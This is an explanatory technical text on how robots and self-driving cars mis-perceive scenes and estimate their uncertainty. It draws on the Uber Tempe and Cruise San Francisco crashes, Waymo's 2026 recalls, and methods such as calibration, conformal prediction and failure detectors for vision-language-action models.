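Tracking links separate sightings of an object to estimate how it is moving. If a person is 8 metres to the left of a car's path and a second later is 6.6 metres away, they are approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in another 4.7 seconds. Without the first sighting, the software has a position but no speed. If it then assumes a speed of zero, it will predict that the person stays 6.6 metres away.

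Prediction can fail even when the robot has a complete history of an object's movement. Waymo once recalled its robotaxis because they might mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). A towed car follows the truck pulling it, whichever way its own wheels point, so software that treats it as an ordinary car can predict the wrong path.

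An early error can pass through all the later steps even when they all work correctly. Once the rescue robot has labelled the radiator as a person, the tracker correctly finds that the "person" is not moving, and the robot predicts that they will stay where they are. The scene now looks like a room with an unconscious survivor, so the robot uses its battery on it. If each of the six steps were right 99 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 94 per cent of the time. This figure is a poor guide to real robots, because one bad input can mislead several steps at once, while a good tracker can make up for a detector's occasional misses.

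### Seeing every object and missing the meaning

A robot may drive through a barrier because it fails to detect it, or because it detects the barrier but does not recognise that the road is closed. In the first case, an operator would need to point out the barrier; in the second, the operator would need to tell the robot what the barrier means. The operator may miss the second error because the barrier appears on the screen correctly outlined and labelled, which can suggest that the robot has interpreted it correctly.

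Ruan and colleagues relate this distinction to Endsley's stages of situation awareness, in which perceiving objects and sensor readings precedes understanding what the scene means. Their system tries to move from perceiving to understanding by scoring laser noise, hazards, radiation and signs of human activity. It treats a phone, key or watch as stronger evidence of a nearby person than a laptop or backpack, and gives more weight to objects lying close together than to scattered ones.

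The system measures how scattered the objects are by comparing their distances from the robot. If a phone lies 2 metres away and a watch 4 metres away, each differs from the average by 1 metre, so the total spread is 2. But if the phone is 3 metres to the robot's left and the watch 3 metres to its right, the formula gives a spread of zero, although the objects are 6 metres apart. The measure can therefore misrepresent the room even when the detector identifies both objects perfectly.

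The four scores are then combined into a single measure of how much attention the scene needs. Before a final rescaling, the measure is the sum of S × e^(S/0.99) over the scores, where S is each score, so one strong signal counts for more than several weak ones. Four scores of 0.3 give 1.62, while one score of 0.9 and three of 0.1 give 2.57, although both sets add up to 1.2. This seems sensible for a rescue, where one strong sign of life should outweigh a generally untidy room. In a mock disaster site, the scores changed as a wheeled robot moved between scenes. Ruan and colleagues leave using the measure to make decisions for later work, so the experiment does not show that it would help robots or operators choose better.

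Waymo's flood recall shows that robotaxis can also detect a hazard without responding to it safely. In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Insurance Journal reports. Waymo described the problem in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. On faster roads, its cars may detect a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross, and slow down but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

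### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian without a history

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The road was dry and had street lighting. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat, but the automated system was in control.

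The table combines details from Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, an article about the crash. The distances assume a steady 40 miles per hour, close to the car's actual speed.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 100 m | Detected an object |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | 100 to 27 m | Changed the label several times and reset the tracking each time |
| 1.5 | 27 m | Placed the object partly in the car's lane, assumed it was motionless and planned to steer round it |
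| 1.2 | 21 m | Identified a bicycle moving into the car's path and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Alerted the operator that the car was slowing down |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software kept changing her label. The labels included "vehicle", "other" and finally "bicycle". With each change, the software discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane. Starting afresh has some logic because cars and cyclists move differently, but her measured positions did not depend on the label. A tracker could have kept them while changing its assumptions about how she might move.

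Even a consistent classification of the woman might not have been enough. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software did not predict that she would cross, because she was not at a crosswalk. The classification and prediction errors each made the other harder to overcome.

Uber's developers had also programmed the car to wait one second after recognising a danger before it responded, because they were worried about false alarms. *Blind Spot* reports that they had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. The car had barely slowed when it hit her. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour. In an idealised calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes, full braking at 21 metres would have cut the speed at impact to about 10 miles per hour.

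The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019), and Arizona later prosecuted her. An operator who was watching the road could have seen a pedestrian under the street lights. But she could not have known from the car that its software kept reclassifying the object ahead, since the alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, and less than five months earlier it had cut safety drivers in each car from two to one.

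Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers over 70 metres in that time, about three times its stopping distance.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, and fled. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes of the crash. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact.

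Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* gives Exponent's account of a perception error that came after the robotaxi hit a pedestrian. She fell out of view of the lidar, the laser scanner the car used to detect objects. The car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped, and the software classified the frontal impact as a side collision.

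That label determined what the car did next. After a frontal impact, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side collision, it was programmed to pull over, which makes sense if another car has scraped its door and it is blocking traffic. The robotaxi drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles per hour, with the pedestrian underneath.

A second error made the first one worse. The car did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it started moving towards a position it had roughly reached. If it had identified its lane correctly, it might have had no reason to move, even though it had misclassified the collision.

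The software had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the impact, but the car still moved after she disappeared from the lidar. A person who had just seen someone fall in front of their car would assume she was still there. The robot needed a similar rule. If a tracked person vanishes close to the car, the robot should treat the space under and around the car as occupied until there is evidence otherwise. This would sometimes leave a car blocking the road for no reason, but that error is much less harmful than moving a car with someone under it.

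A remote operator would have found it very hard to intervene. At 7.7 miles per hour a car covers 20 feet in under two seconds, so even allowing for acceleration, the manoeuvre probably lasted only a few seconds. In that time the operator would have had to receive the pictures, work out where the pedestrian was and order a stop. A rule that kept the car still until a person had checked would have given the operator time to do this.

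California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise says one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Waymo's closed lanes, 2026

Waymo's problems on freeways in 2026 mostly involved the last step of the chain. The company's first recall over freeway construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into such zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

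According to the filing, the May events may have occurred because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might detect the cones and still drive between them because its program ranks the gap as safer than staying in its lane. A label on the operator's screen would not show that ranking.

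Waymo suspended freeway driving, and in June it began installing software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available for cars that had entered a zone. According to the filing, cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, while Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that they returned in California and Arizona in late July and early August.

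The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three appear to involve the cars described in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), which entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

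At least 15 of the 24 entries from April to November come from three days: five from 19 April, seven from 18 May and three from 9 November. Cars with the same software can all misread the same cones in the same way, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately. So an operator who helps one car may find several others making the same mistake at the same time.

The police incident happened on Interstate 280 in early November (reports date it to the 6th or about the 10th). The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, which holds back traffic, so that workers could clear debris. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes to stop anyone from passing. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo robotaxi edged towards an opening near the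 patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the robotaxi went back into line. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

In this account, the robotaxi seems to have seen the patrol cars, since it avoided hitting them and looked for a way round. That would be reasonable if they had been slow or badly driven vehicles. To behave correctly, it had to infer from the way the officers drove that they were closing the road, because no sign or lane marking showed the closure.

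Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour as much as rule-following, and that companies will have to solve such situations one by one. The June recall gives this concern some support, since Waymo updated its software for construction zones and its cars entered closed lanes again a few months later. But judging whether the update worked would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it, not just how many they entered.

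California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. The company also paused freeway trips in its other markets. Paoletto reports that it planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist back in the car.

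On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which seem to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy for it by the end of the month and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says this recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this second problem on 6 November.

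As in the Cruise crash, the robot needed to keep track of something it could no longer detect. An officer's order to stop still applies when a bus passes between the officer and the car, just as a pedestrian is still there when the lidar no longer detects her.

### Crash rates and unusual scenes

These cases became known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often robotaxis crash. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If this holds across the fleet, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent many injuries, even with the failures described above.

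An average crash rate can still hide a serious weakness in rare scenes. Suppose closed lanes make up 0.1 per cent of the distance driven, and a robotaxi crashes ten times as often as a human there but 95 per cent less often everywhere else. If humans crash equally often in both settings, the robotaxi's overall crash rate is 0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.06 of the human rate. Its overall reduction in crashes would be 94 per cent instead of 95, even though road workers would face ten times the risk.

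Crash rates also leave out near misses. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions, so they are not counted as serious crashes, although the DMV considered them dangerous enough for a ban. The crash rate is the better measure for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi, but an operator deciding when to watch a car more closely needs to know which scenes the car misreads.

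### Robots that learn the whole chain at once

Some newer robots have no separate labels or tracks to inspect. They use a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements. Zhou and colleagues combined a pretrained model of this kind with an operator's joystick commands. Because such a model learns from many examples, it is not limited to a fixed list of objects and may help with scenes that no programmer anticipated. For instance, it might learn to stay behind a patrol car that blocks several lanes without anyone writing a rule about traffic breaks.

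The drawback is that the cause of a failure is harder to find. Zhou and colleagues' model usually failed when it worked alone, but its success rate does not show whether it overlooked the object, mistook it for another, misunderstood the instruction or saw everything correctly and moved badly. In Tempe, investigators could read the changing labels and find when the tracking history disappeared. If a model produces no such intermediate results, investigators have only the input images and the resulting movements to examine.

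Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, for example by moving the camera, replacing the cup with a bottle, or changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. If the arm still reaches for the place where the cup used to be, the model has probably learned a movement that suits a familiar scene and responds too little to what is on the table. An operator who sees the arm move without hesitating in roughly the right direction would have no reason to suspect this until the gripper closed on nothing.

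## How a robot estimates its uncertainty, and how the estimate fails

If a robot arm reported a low chance of success before a grasp, its operator would be less surprised when the gripper closed on nothing. Most learned perception and control software can estimate this chance, but the estimate often stays high when the robot is wrong, especially in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

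Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, distinguish uncertainty due to noise (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge (epistemic). Uncertainty is aleatoric when, for example, smoke blurs the rescue robot's thermal image until a person and a radiator look the same. More training would not help the software tell them apart in that image, because the information is missing. An example of epistemic uncertainty is a sharp image of a survivor wrapped in a foil blanket, which hides body heat and appeared in none of the training images. Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by adding such images to the training data.

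An operator cannot interpret the blurred picture any better than the robot can, so it would be more useful to send the robot closer. But the operator may recognise the foil blanket at once.

### How the software arrives at a number

Most classifiers compute a raw score z for each label and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(label) = e^(z of that label) / (the sum of e^z over all labels)

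If the raw scores are 4 for "person" and 2 for "radiator", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of −3 and −5 give the same probabilities, although both scores are low and the object may be neither. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the listed labels, which is one reason a classifier can be confident about a kind of object it was never trained on.

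An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. Suppose four networks each give "person" a probability of 0.5. Their agreement suggests that the uncertainty comes from noise that makes the picture ambiguous. If two of them give 0.95 and two give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests a lack of knowledge. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 bits when all four give 0.5, and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits when they split. But networks trained on the same pictures can share a weakness and all give the same wrong answer.

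Ensembles take a lot of computation because every network has to run on every picture. Dropout takes less, running one network several times with different parts switched off, but Kumar and colleagues note that its estimates are often poorly calibrated. Bayesian networks, which assign probabilities to the network's internal weights, also need several runs and can be too slow to control a moving robot.

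An evidential network needs only one run. It outputs an amount of evidence for each label instead of a raw score. With two labels, the usual formula adds 1 to each amount, then divides each result by their total to get the probabilities. The uncertainty is 2 divided by the same total. Evidence of 9 for "person" and 9 for "radiator" gives a total of 20, probabilities of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1. No evidence for either gives the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 1. The method can fail because the network has to learn to output little evidence for unfamiliar objects, and its training data may not contain examples from which it can learn this.

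Detectors of unfamiliar input measure how far a new input lies from the training data. They usually compare features, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from a picture before producing its answer. A nearest-neighbour detector takes the average distance to the most similar stored examples. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input is from the centre of the data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. For example, if brightness averages 100 in the training pictures with a standard deviation of 10, a picture with a brightness of 140 is four standard deviations away. Another method, random network distillation, trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs. The copy tends to be worse on unfamiliar inputs, so a large error serves as a warning. None of these methods measures whether the robot's answer is wrong. A robot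 trained on blue cups may detect a red cup as unfamiliar and still be able to grasp it.

### Checking confidence against results

A robot's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the robot is right. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If a detector makes 1,000 detections with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 780 of them are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.9 − 0.78 = 0.12.

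The expected calibration error averages such gaps. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin and weight it by the number of predictions in the bin. If the same detector makes another 1,000 detections at 0.6 confidence and 640 are right, the gap there is 0.04 and the expected calibration error is 0.08. The average uses the absolute value of each gap, so overconfidence in one bin does not cancel out underconfidence in another.

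Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help an operator find errors. If the detector reported 0.78 for each of the first 1,000 detections, its calibration error for them would be zero, but an operator could not tell which 220 were wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

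Engineers can often correct the confidence without retraining the network. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled test cases. With a constant of 2, the scores of 4 and 2 become 2 and 1, and the probability of "person" falls from 0.88 to 0.73, but the label stays the same. The right constant for one set of conditions may be wrong for another, and the method does not guarantee an error rate.

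### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, but for a set of answers instead of a single one. The designer chooses an error rate e, such as 0.1, and the method builds sets that contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. It can be applied to almost any existing model. The steps are:

1. Collect n cases with known answers that the model was not trained on. For each one, compute a score that is high when the right answer fits the model's output badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
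2. Sort the scores and compute the rank k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − e)), where "ceil" means rounding up. The threshold is the k-th smallest score. With n = 99 and e = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new case, compute the score of every possible answer and put all those at or below the threshold into the set.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.88 to "person" and 0.12 to "radiator", the set contains only "person". If it gives 0.6 to "person", 0.3 to "radiator" and 0.1 to "dog", the set contains "person" and "radiator", and the robot has a reason to ask for help.

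The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally probable. This holds if all 100 are drawn at random from the same conditions. Ignoring ties, the right answer's score in the new case is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right answer exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90/100. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − e because of how k was chosen.

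This argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives high scores to right answers, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. With fewer than nine calibration cases and e = 0.1, k is larger than n, so no threshold exists and the set must include every possible answer.

### Why 90 per cent on average may not be enough

The guarantee holds on average over all the cases the robot may meet. Suppose 90 per cent of scenes are common and 10 per cent are rare, and the sets contain the right answer in 97 per cent of common scenes but only 27 per cent of rare ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.9, so the guarantee is met even though the sets miss the right answer in almost three out of four rare scenes.

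The average also includes sets of every size. Suppose that the set contains every label in 20 of 100 cases and only one label in the other 80. The 20 full sets always include the correct label, so the method can reach 90 per cent overall with only 70 of the 80 single labels correct. A robot that acts alone whenever the set has one label would then be wrong in 12.5 per cent of those cases, more than the chosen 10 per cent.

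Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, measured how the reliability of uncertainty estimates varies with distance in software that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from a picture. On computer-generated pictures like those used for calibration, a region meant to contain the true position 90 per cent of the time did so for 92.9 per cent of the nearest fifth of satellites but only 80.9 per cent of the farthest fifth. Scaling the region by distance overcorrected, so that it contained the true position for 73.9 per cent of the nearest fifth and 96.4 per cent of the farthest. Engineers can calibrate each distance range separately, but they need enough labelled cases in every range, and rare scenes are hard to collect.

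Standard conformal prediction gives a robot the same safety margin all along its path. Kumar and colleagues instead train a small network to set the margin from 20 features, including the width of the passage and the density of obstacles, and then calibrate the result on separate data. They compared the two methods on five simulated maps with faults such as the laser scanner missing glass. The robot reached its goal in 91.5 per cent of trials with the adaptive margin, 87.8 per cent with the fixed margin and about 78 per cent with no margin. The adaptive margin lengthened the path by 4.5 per cent and the fixed margin by 12.2 per cent.

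The adaptive method still guarantees coverage only on average. When Kumar and colleagues used it to draw boxes around objects, they deliberately set a lower coverage target for large objects, and coverage was 94.2 per cent for small objects and 84.7 per cent for large ones. This could be the wrong choice on a vehicle, because objects that look large are often close. Some of the efficiency gain also came from lower coverage. On one set of photographs, the average answer set shrank from 1.73 to 1.56 labels, but coverage fell from 89.6 to 88.0 per cent.

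### When conditions change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability because the new cases no longer come from the same conditions as the calibration cases. Dolgov tested this with photographs of a satellite model in a laboratory. The software had been trained and calibrated only on computer-generated pictures, which is usual for spacecraft because very few labelled pictures from orbit exist. For each photograph, it produced a range of orientations meant to contain the true one 90 per cent of the time.

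The stated range contained the true orientation in 89 to 91 per cent of cases on new computer-generated pictures. In the laboratory, coverage fell to between 21 and 38 per cent under diffuse light, and to between 9 and 15 per cent under a lamp that imitated the sun. The range was no wider than before, so a navigation system could not have distinguished the wrong estimates from the right ones. To restore 90 per cent coverage under the lamp, one version would have needed to widen its range from about 29 degrees to 160 degrees either side of the estimate, which covers 78 per cent of all possible orientations.

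Less accurate versions of the software kept more of their coverage under the lamp, between 53 and 71 per cent. But their ranges already included about half of all orientations, which is too vague to steer by. A robot's coverage after a shift therefore has to be judged together with the size of its answer sets.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) found the same kind of silent failure with a different network on the same pictures. It used image-translation software to make the computer-generated pictures look like the real ones, then calibrated on the translated pictures. This restored coverage for error rates of 10 per cent or more, although many of the sets were larger than necessary. The method needs real pictures of the new conditions, but they can be unlabelled. How well it works elsewhere depends on how closely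 the translated pictures' scores match those of the real ones, which engineers cannot check without labels.

Other repairs make different assumptions:

- **Weighting** gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. If fog appeared in 5 per cent of the calibration pictures and appears in 20 per cent of the new ones, each foggy picture counts four times. With no foggy pictures to weight, the method fails. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found that it gave no usable answer for up to 76 per cent of points, even under mild shifts where it was valid in principle.
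- **Online adjustment** widens the sets after a miss and narrows them after a success. It has to find out the right answer each time, which Dolgov points out is impossible for a spacecraft navigating alone. An operator who corrects a robot's labels could supply the answers, but only for the cases that the operator checks.
- **A wider threshold** can cover any shift up to a stated size, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) explains. The engineers have to choose that size in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the actual shift is larger.
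- **The model's own labels** can stand in for the missing right answers when engineers recalibrate on new data. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a lower limit on coverage for this method if the shift is bounded. In tests on standard image collections it reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger sets. If the model is confidently wrong in the new conditions, many of its labels will be wrong too.

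Another risk raised in the engineering benchmark is a shift that leaves the inputs looking normal but changes their relationship to the right answer. For example, a worn gripper might drop a cup that looks exactly like the cups in the calibration data. Neither a detector of unfamiliar pictures nor a method that weights cases by appearance would reveal the problem. In the same benchmark, an ensemble could still rank its errors correctly under a severe shift but understated their size. A robot using such an ensemble could show its operator which estimates to check first, but not how far wrong they might be.

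### Errors that build up over many steps

A robot following a route makes a series of decisions. If each of its answer sets has a 90 per cent chance of containing the right move and the misses are independent, the chance that all ten sets on a ten-step route contain the right move is only 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. In practice the misses are not independent, because a wrong turn changes what the robot sees afterwards.

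Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, studied software that follows spoken-style directions, such as "enter the second door", through scanned buildings. The usual method pools the steps of all calibration routes as if they were separate cases. In buildings the software had not been trained in, with a target of 90 per cent, the method's sets of possible moves included the correct one at 85 to 89 per cent of steps. With a target of 70 per cent, they included it at only 61 to 65 per cent of steps, and most sets had shrunk to a single move.

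The alternative takes the worst score from each route, so 99 routes of any length give 99 calibration scores. If the worst score of a new route is at or below the threshold, every other score on that route is too. Only whole routes now have to be exchangeable, so steps within a route may depend on each other. The guarantee is also stronger, because it gives the probability that the set contains the right move at every step of a route. The method also divides each score by 2 minus the highest probability at that step, which lets more moves into the set when the model is unsure.

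Coverage of single steps in the unfamiliar buildings rose to between 94 and 99 per cent, but the sets of possible moves became larger. For one model, the average set grew from 2.6 to 6.7 moves, which gives a robot or its operator much less guidance. Some loss of precision is hard to avoid because one difficult junction can determine the score for an entire route.

Feliren and colleagues found that the guarantee for whole routes held when they drew the calibration and test routes at random from the same pool. In unfamiliar buildings, coverage of whole routes fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and data. Calibrating by route solves the problem of dependent steps, but the robot still needs calibration routes from buildings like the one it will enter.

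### Confidence in robots that learn movements directly

Vision-language-action models produce movements instead of labels, so their confidence is harder to interpret. OpenVLA, an open-source model, outputs seven numbers for each arm movement, each picked from a fixed list. Zollo and Zemel take the average probability of the seven chosen values as the model's confidence that it will complete the task. They tested this measure on 22 combinations of model and task set, each with 500 simulated trials, and recorded the confidence before the arm moved.

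OpenVLA's calibration error was 0.06 on a set of simple tasks with objects, where it succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and 0.38 on ten longer tasks, where it succeeded 53 per cent of the time. Another model, NORA, succeeded more often on the object tasks, at 96 per cent, but had a higher calibration error of 0.21. Only 4 per cent of NORA's trials failed, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of that error, and its confidence must mostly have been far too low.

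Zollo and Zemel also replaced each trial's confidence with the average for its task set. This generally made little difference to the Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome), so the individual confidence values added little information about which trials would fail. Two studies of OpenVLA on the ten longer tasks support this, with AUROC values close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, measured 0.45 for the model's own confidence, and *SAFE* (2025) reports values between 0.44 and 0.54 for several similar measures.

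One explanation is that these probabilities concern the next movement, not the outcome of the task. An arm that has dropped a bottle may still have an obvious next movement, so its confidence can stay high after success has become impossible. In Zollo and Zemel's trials, calibration was best about halfway through a task and often got worse towards the end. In one trial, confidence fell sharply below a threshold before the arm knocked over a wine bottle, early enough for a monitor to have stopped the arm. In another, confidence fell below the same threshold during a successful grasp.

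Two simple corrections reduced the calibration error. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction lowered OpenVLA's error on the object tasks from 0.060 to 0.036, though it helped other models much less. Correcting each of the seven numbers separately cut the error by almost 20 per cent in some cases. This correction allows for the possibility that the confidence is off by different amounts for different movements, such as opening the gripper and turning the wrist. These results all come from simulation and mostly from familiar tasks, so they probably show the models at their best.

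Godwin retrained OpenVLA so that its confidence would be higher in successful attempts than in failed ones at a similar point in the same task. On 100 test cases, the AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.73, but the average success rate fell from 58 to 55 per cent. The same probabilities determine both the confidence and the movement, so changing one can disturb the other. A simple detector that used the original model's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.64 and left the model's movements unchanged. The test was too small to establish that retraining was better than using the detector.

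The *SAFE* detector also reads internal features. It is a small network trained on both successful and failed attempts at several tasks, and its designers tested it on tasks it had not been trained on. The table gives the average AUROC over four combinations of model and simulator:

| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
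| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| SAFE, simplest version | 0.81 | 0.78 |

SAFE was hardly better than measuring distances on familiar tasks. It did better on new tasks, where everything looks somewhat unfamiliar and distance predicts failure less well. An AUROC of 0.78 still means that a randomly chosen failure gets a lower risk score than a randomly chosen success about one time in five.

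*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful attempts. With an error rate of 10 per cent, at most about ten in 100 successful attempts should trigger a false alarm. This does not limit how many failures the detector misses, because *SAFE* does not use failed attempts to set the threshold. The limit on false alarms strictly applies only to tasks like those used for calibration.

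Examples of failure are scarce because collecting them can mean breaking things. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, create artificial failures by altering recordings of successful attempts, and use them to train a model that recognises failures from images. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure and combines two lightweight detectors that catch different kinds of problems. It also measures how early an alarm comes, which matters because an operator cannot prevent a spill after the cup has tipped over. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) trains a network's estimate of the chance of success at each step to match its estimate at the next step, and the last estimate to match the outcome. If the estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.3 when a cup slips, training lowers the earlier estimate too, so the network can learn which situations tend to come before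 a slip.

### Uncertainty lost between perception and planning

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it reaches the software that chooses the action. Suppose perception gives an object a probability of 0.55 of being a bicycle and 0.45 of being a parked trailer, but passes on only the label "bicycle". The planner then acts as if the label were certain. A small change in the image can switch the label and therefore the plan, much as the Uber car's labels kept changing in Tempe. Training perception and planning together as one system does not necessarily help. *SUPER-AD* (2025) observes that when perception is uncertain in such systems, the planner has no mechanism to recognise this or compensate for it.

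Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared two driving systems that passed different amounts of uncertainty about object classes from perception to planning. In a simulator where each decision changed what happened next, the system that passed on more uncertainty coped better with complex traffic. The researchers caution that such planners may also be sensitive to badly calibrated probabilities, so passing these on could do harm.

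A planner does not need to resolve every uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes to measure how much better the plan would become if a given uncertainty were resolved. Suppose an object on the road is an empty bag with a probability of 0.8 and a bag of bricks with a probability of 0.2. Stopping carries a penalty of 10, driving over an empty bag carries none and hitting bricks carries a penalty of 100. Without more information, driving on has an expected penalty of 20, so the car should stop and accept the penalty of 10. If it could identify the object, it would stop only for bricks, with an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Identifying the object is therefore worth 8. If the next lane is free and steering round the object carries a penalty of only 1, identifying it reduces the expected penalty from 1 to 0.2 and is worth just 0.8, although the probabilities are the same.

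### Robots that assess their own abilities

Operators often need to know whether the robot can do a whole job, not just whether it has identified an object. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues define proficiency by the probability and extent of success, the time available, the variations in the environment and the standard the work must meet. A rescue robot that needs an hour to search a room is not proficient if the air in the room will last 20 minutes. The robot can assess itself before, during or after a task. It can report a probability, give measurements that help predict its performance, or explain what causes its limits.

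One way to test a robot's uncertainty estimates is to let it decline the cases it is least confident about and see whether its accuracy on the rest improves. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 cases right when it declines none. If it declines 20 and would have got 12 of those wrong, it gets 72 of the remaining 80 right, and its accuracy rises to 90 per cent. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, its accuracy would stay at about 80 per cent however many cases it declined.

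Bray and Cheng (2026), in *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?*, tested self-assessment in simulated robots made of wheeled modules that can separate and rejoin in new arrangements. A weak module is hard to detect while its neighbours pull it along. In one example, a module with a wheel at half voltage achieved 99.6 per cent of its commanded diagonal motion as part of a group of six, but only 87.1 per cent alone. After a 12-second test drive, their software estimates the minimum ability of every possible group of modules to move in each of ten directions.

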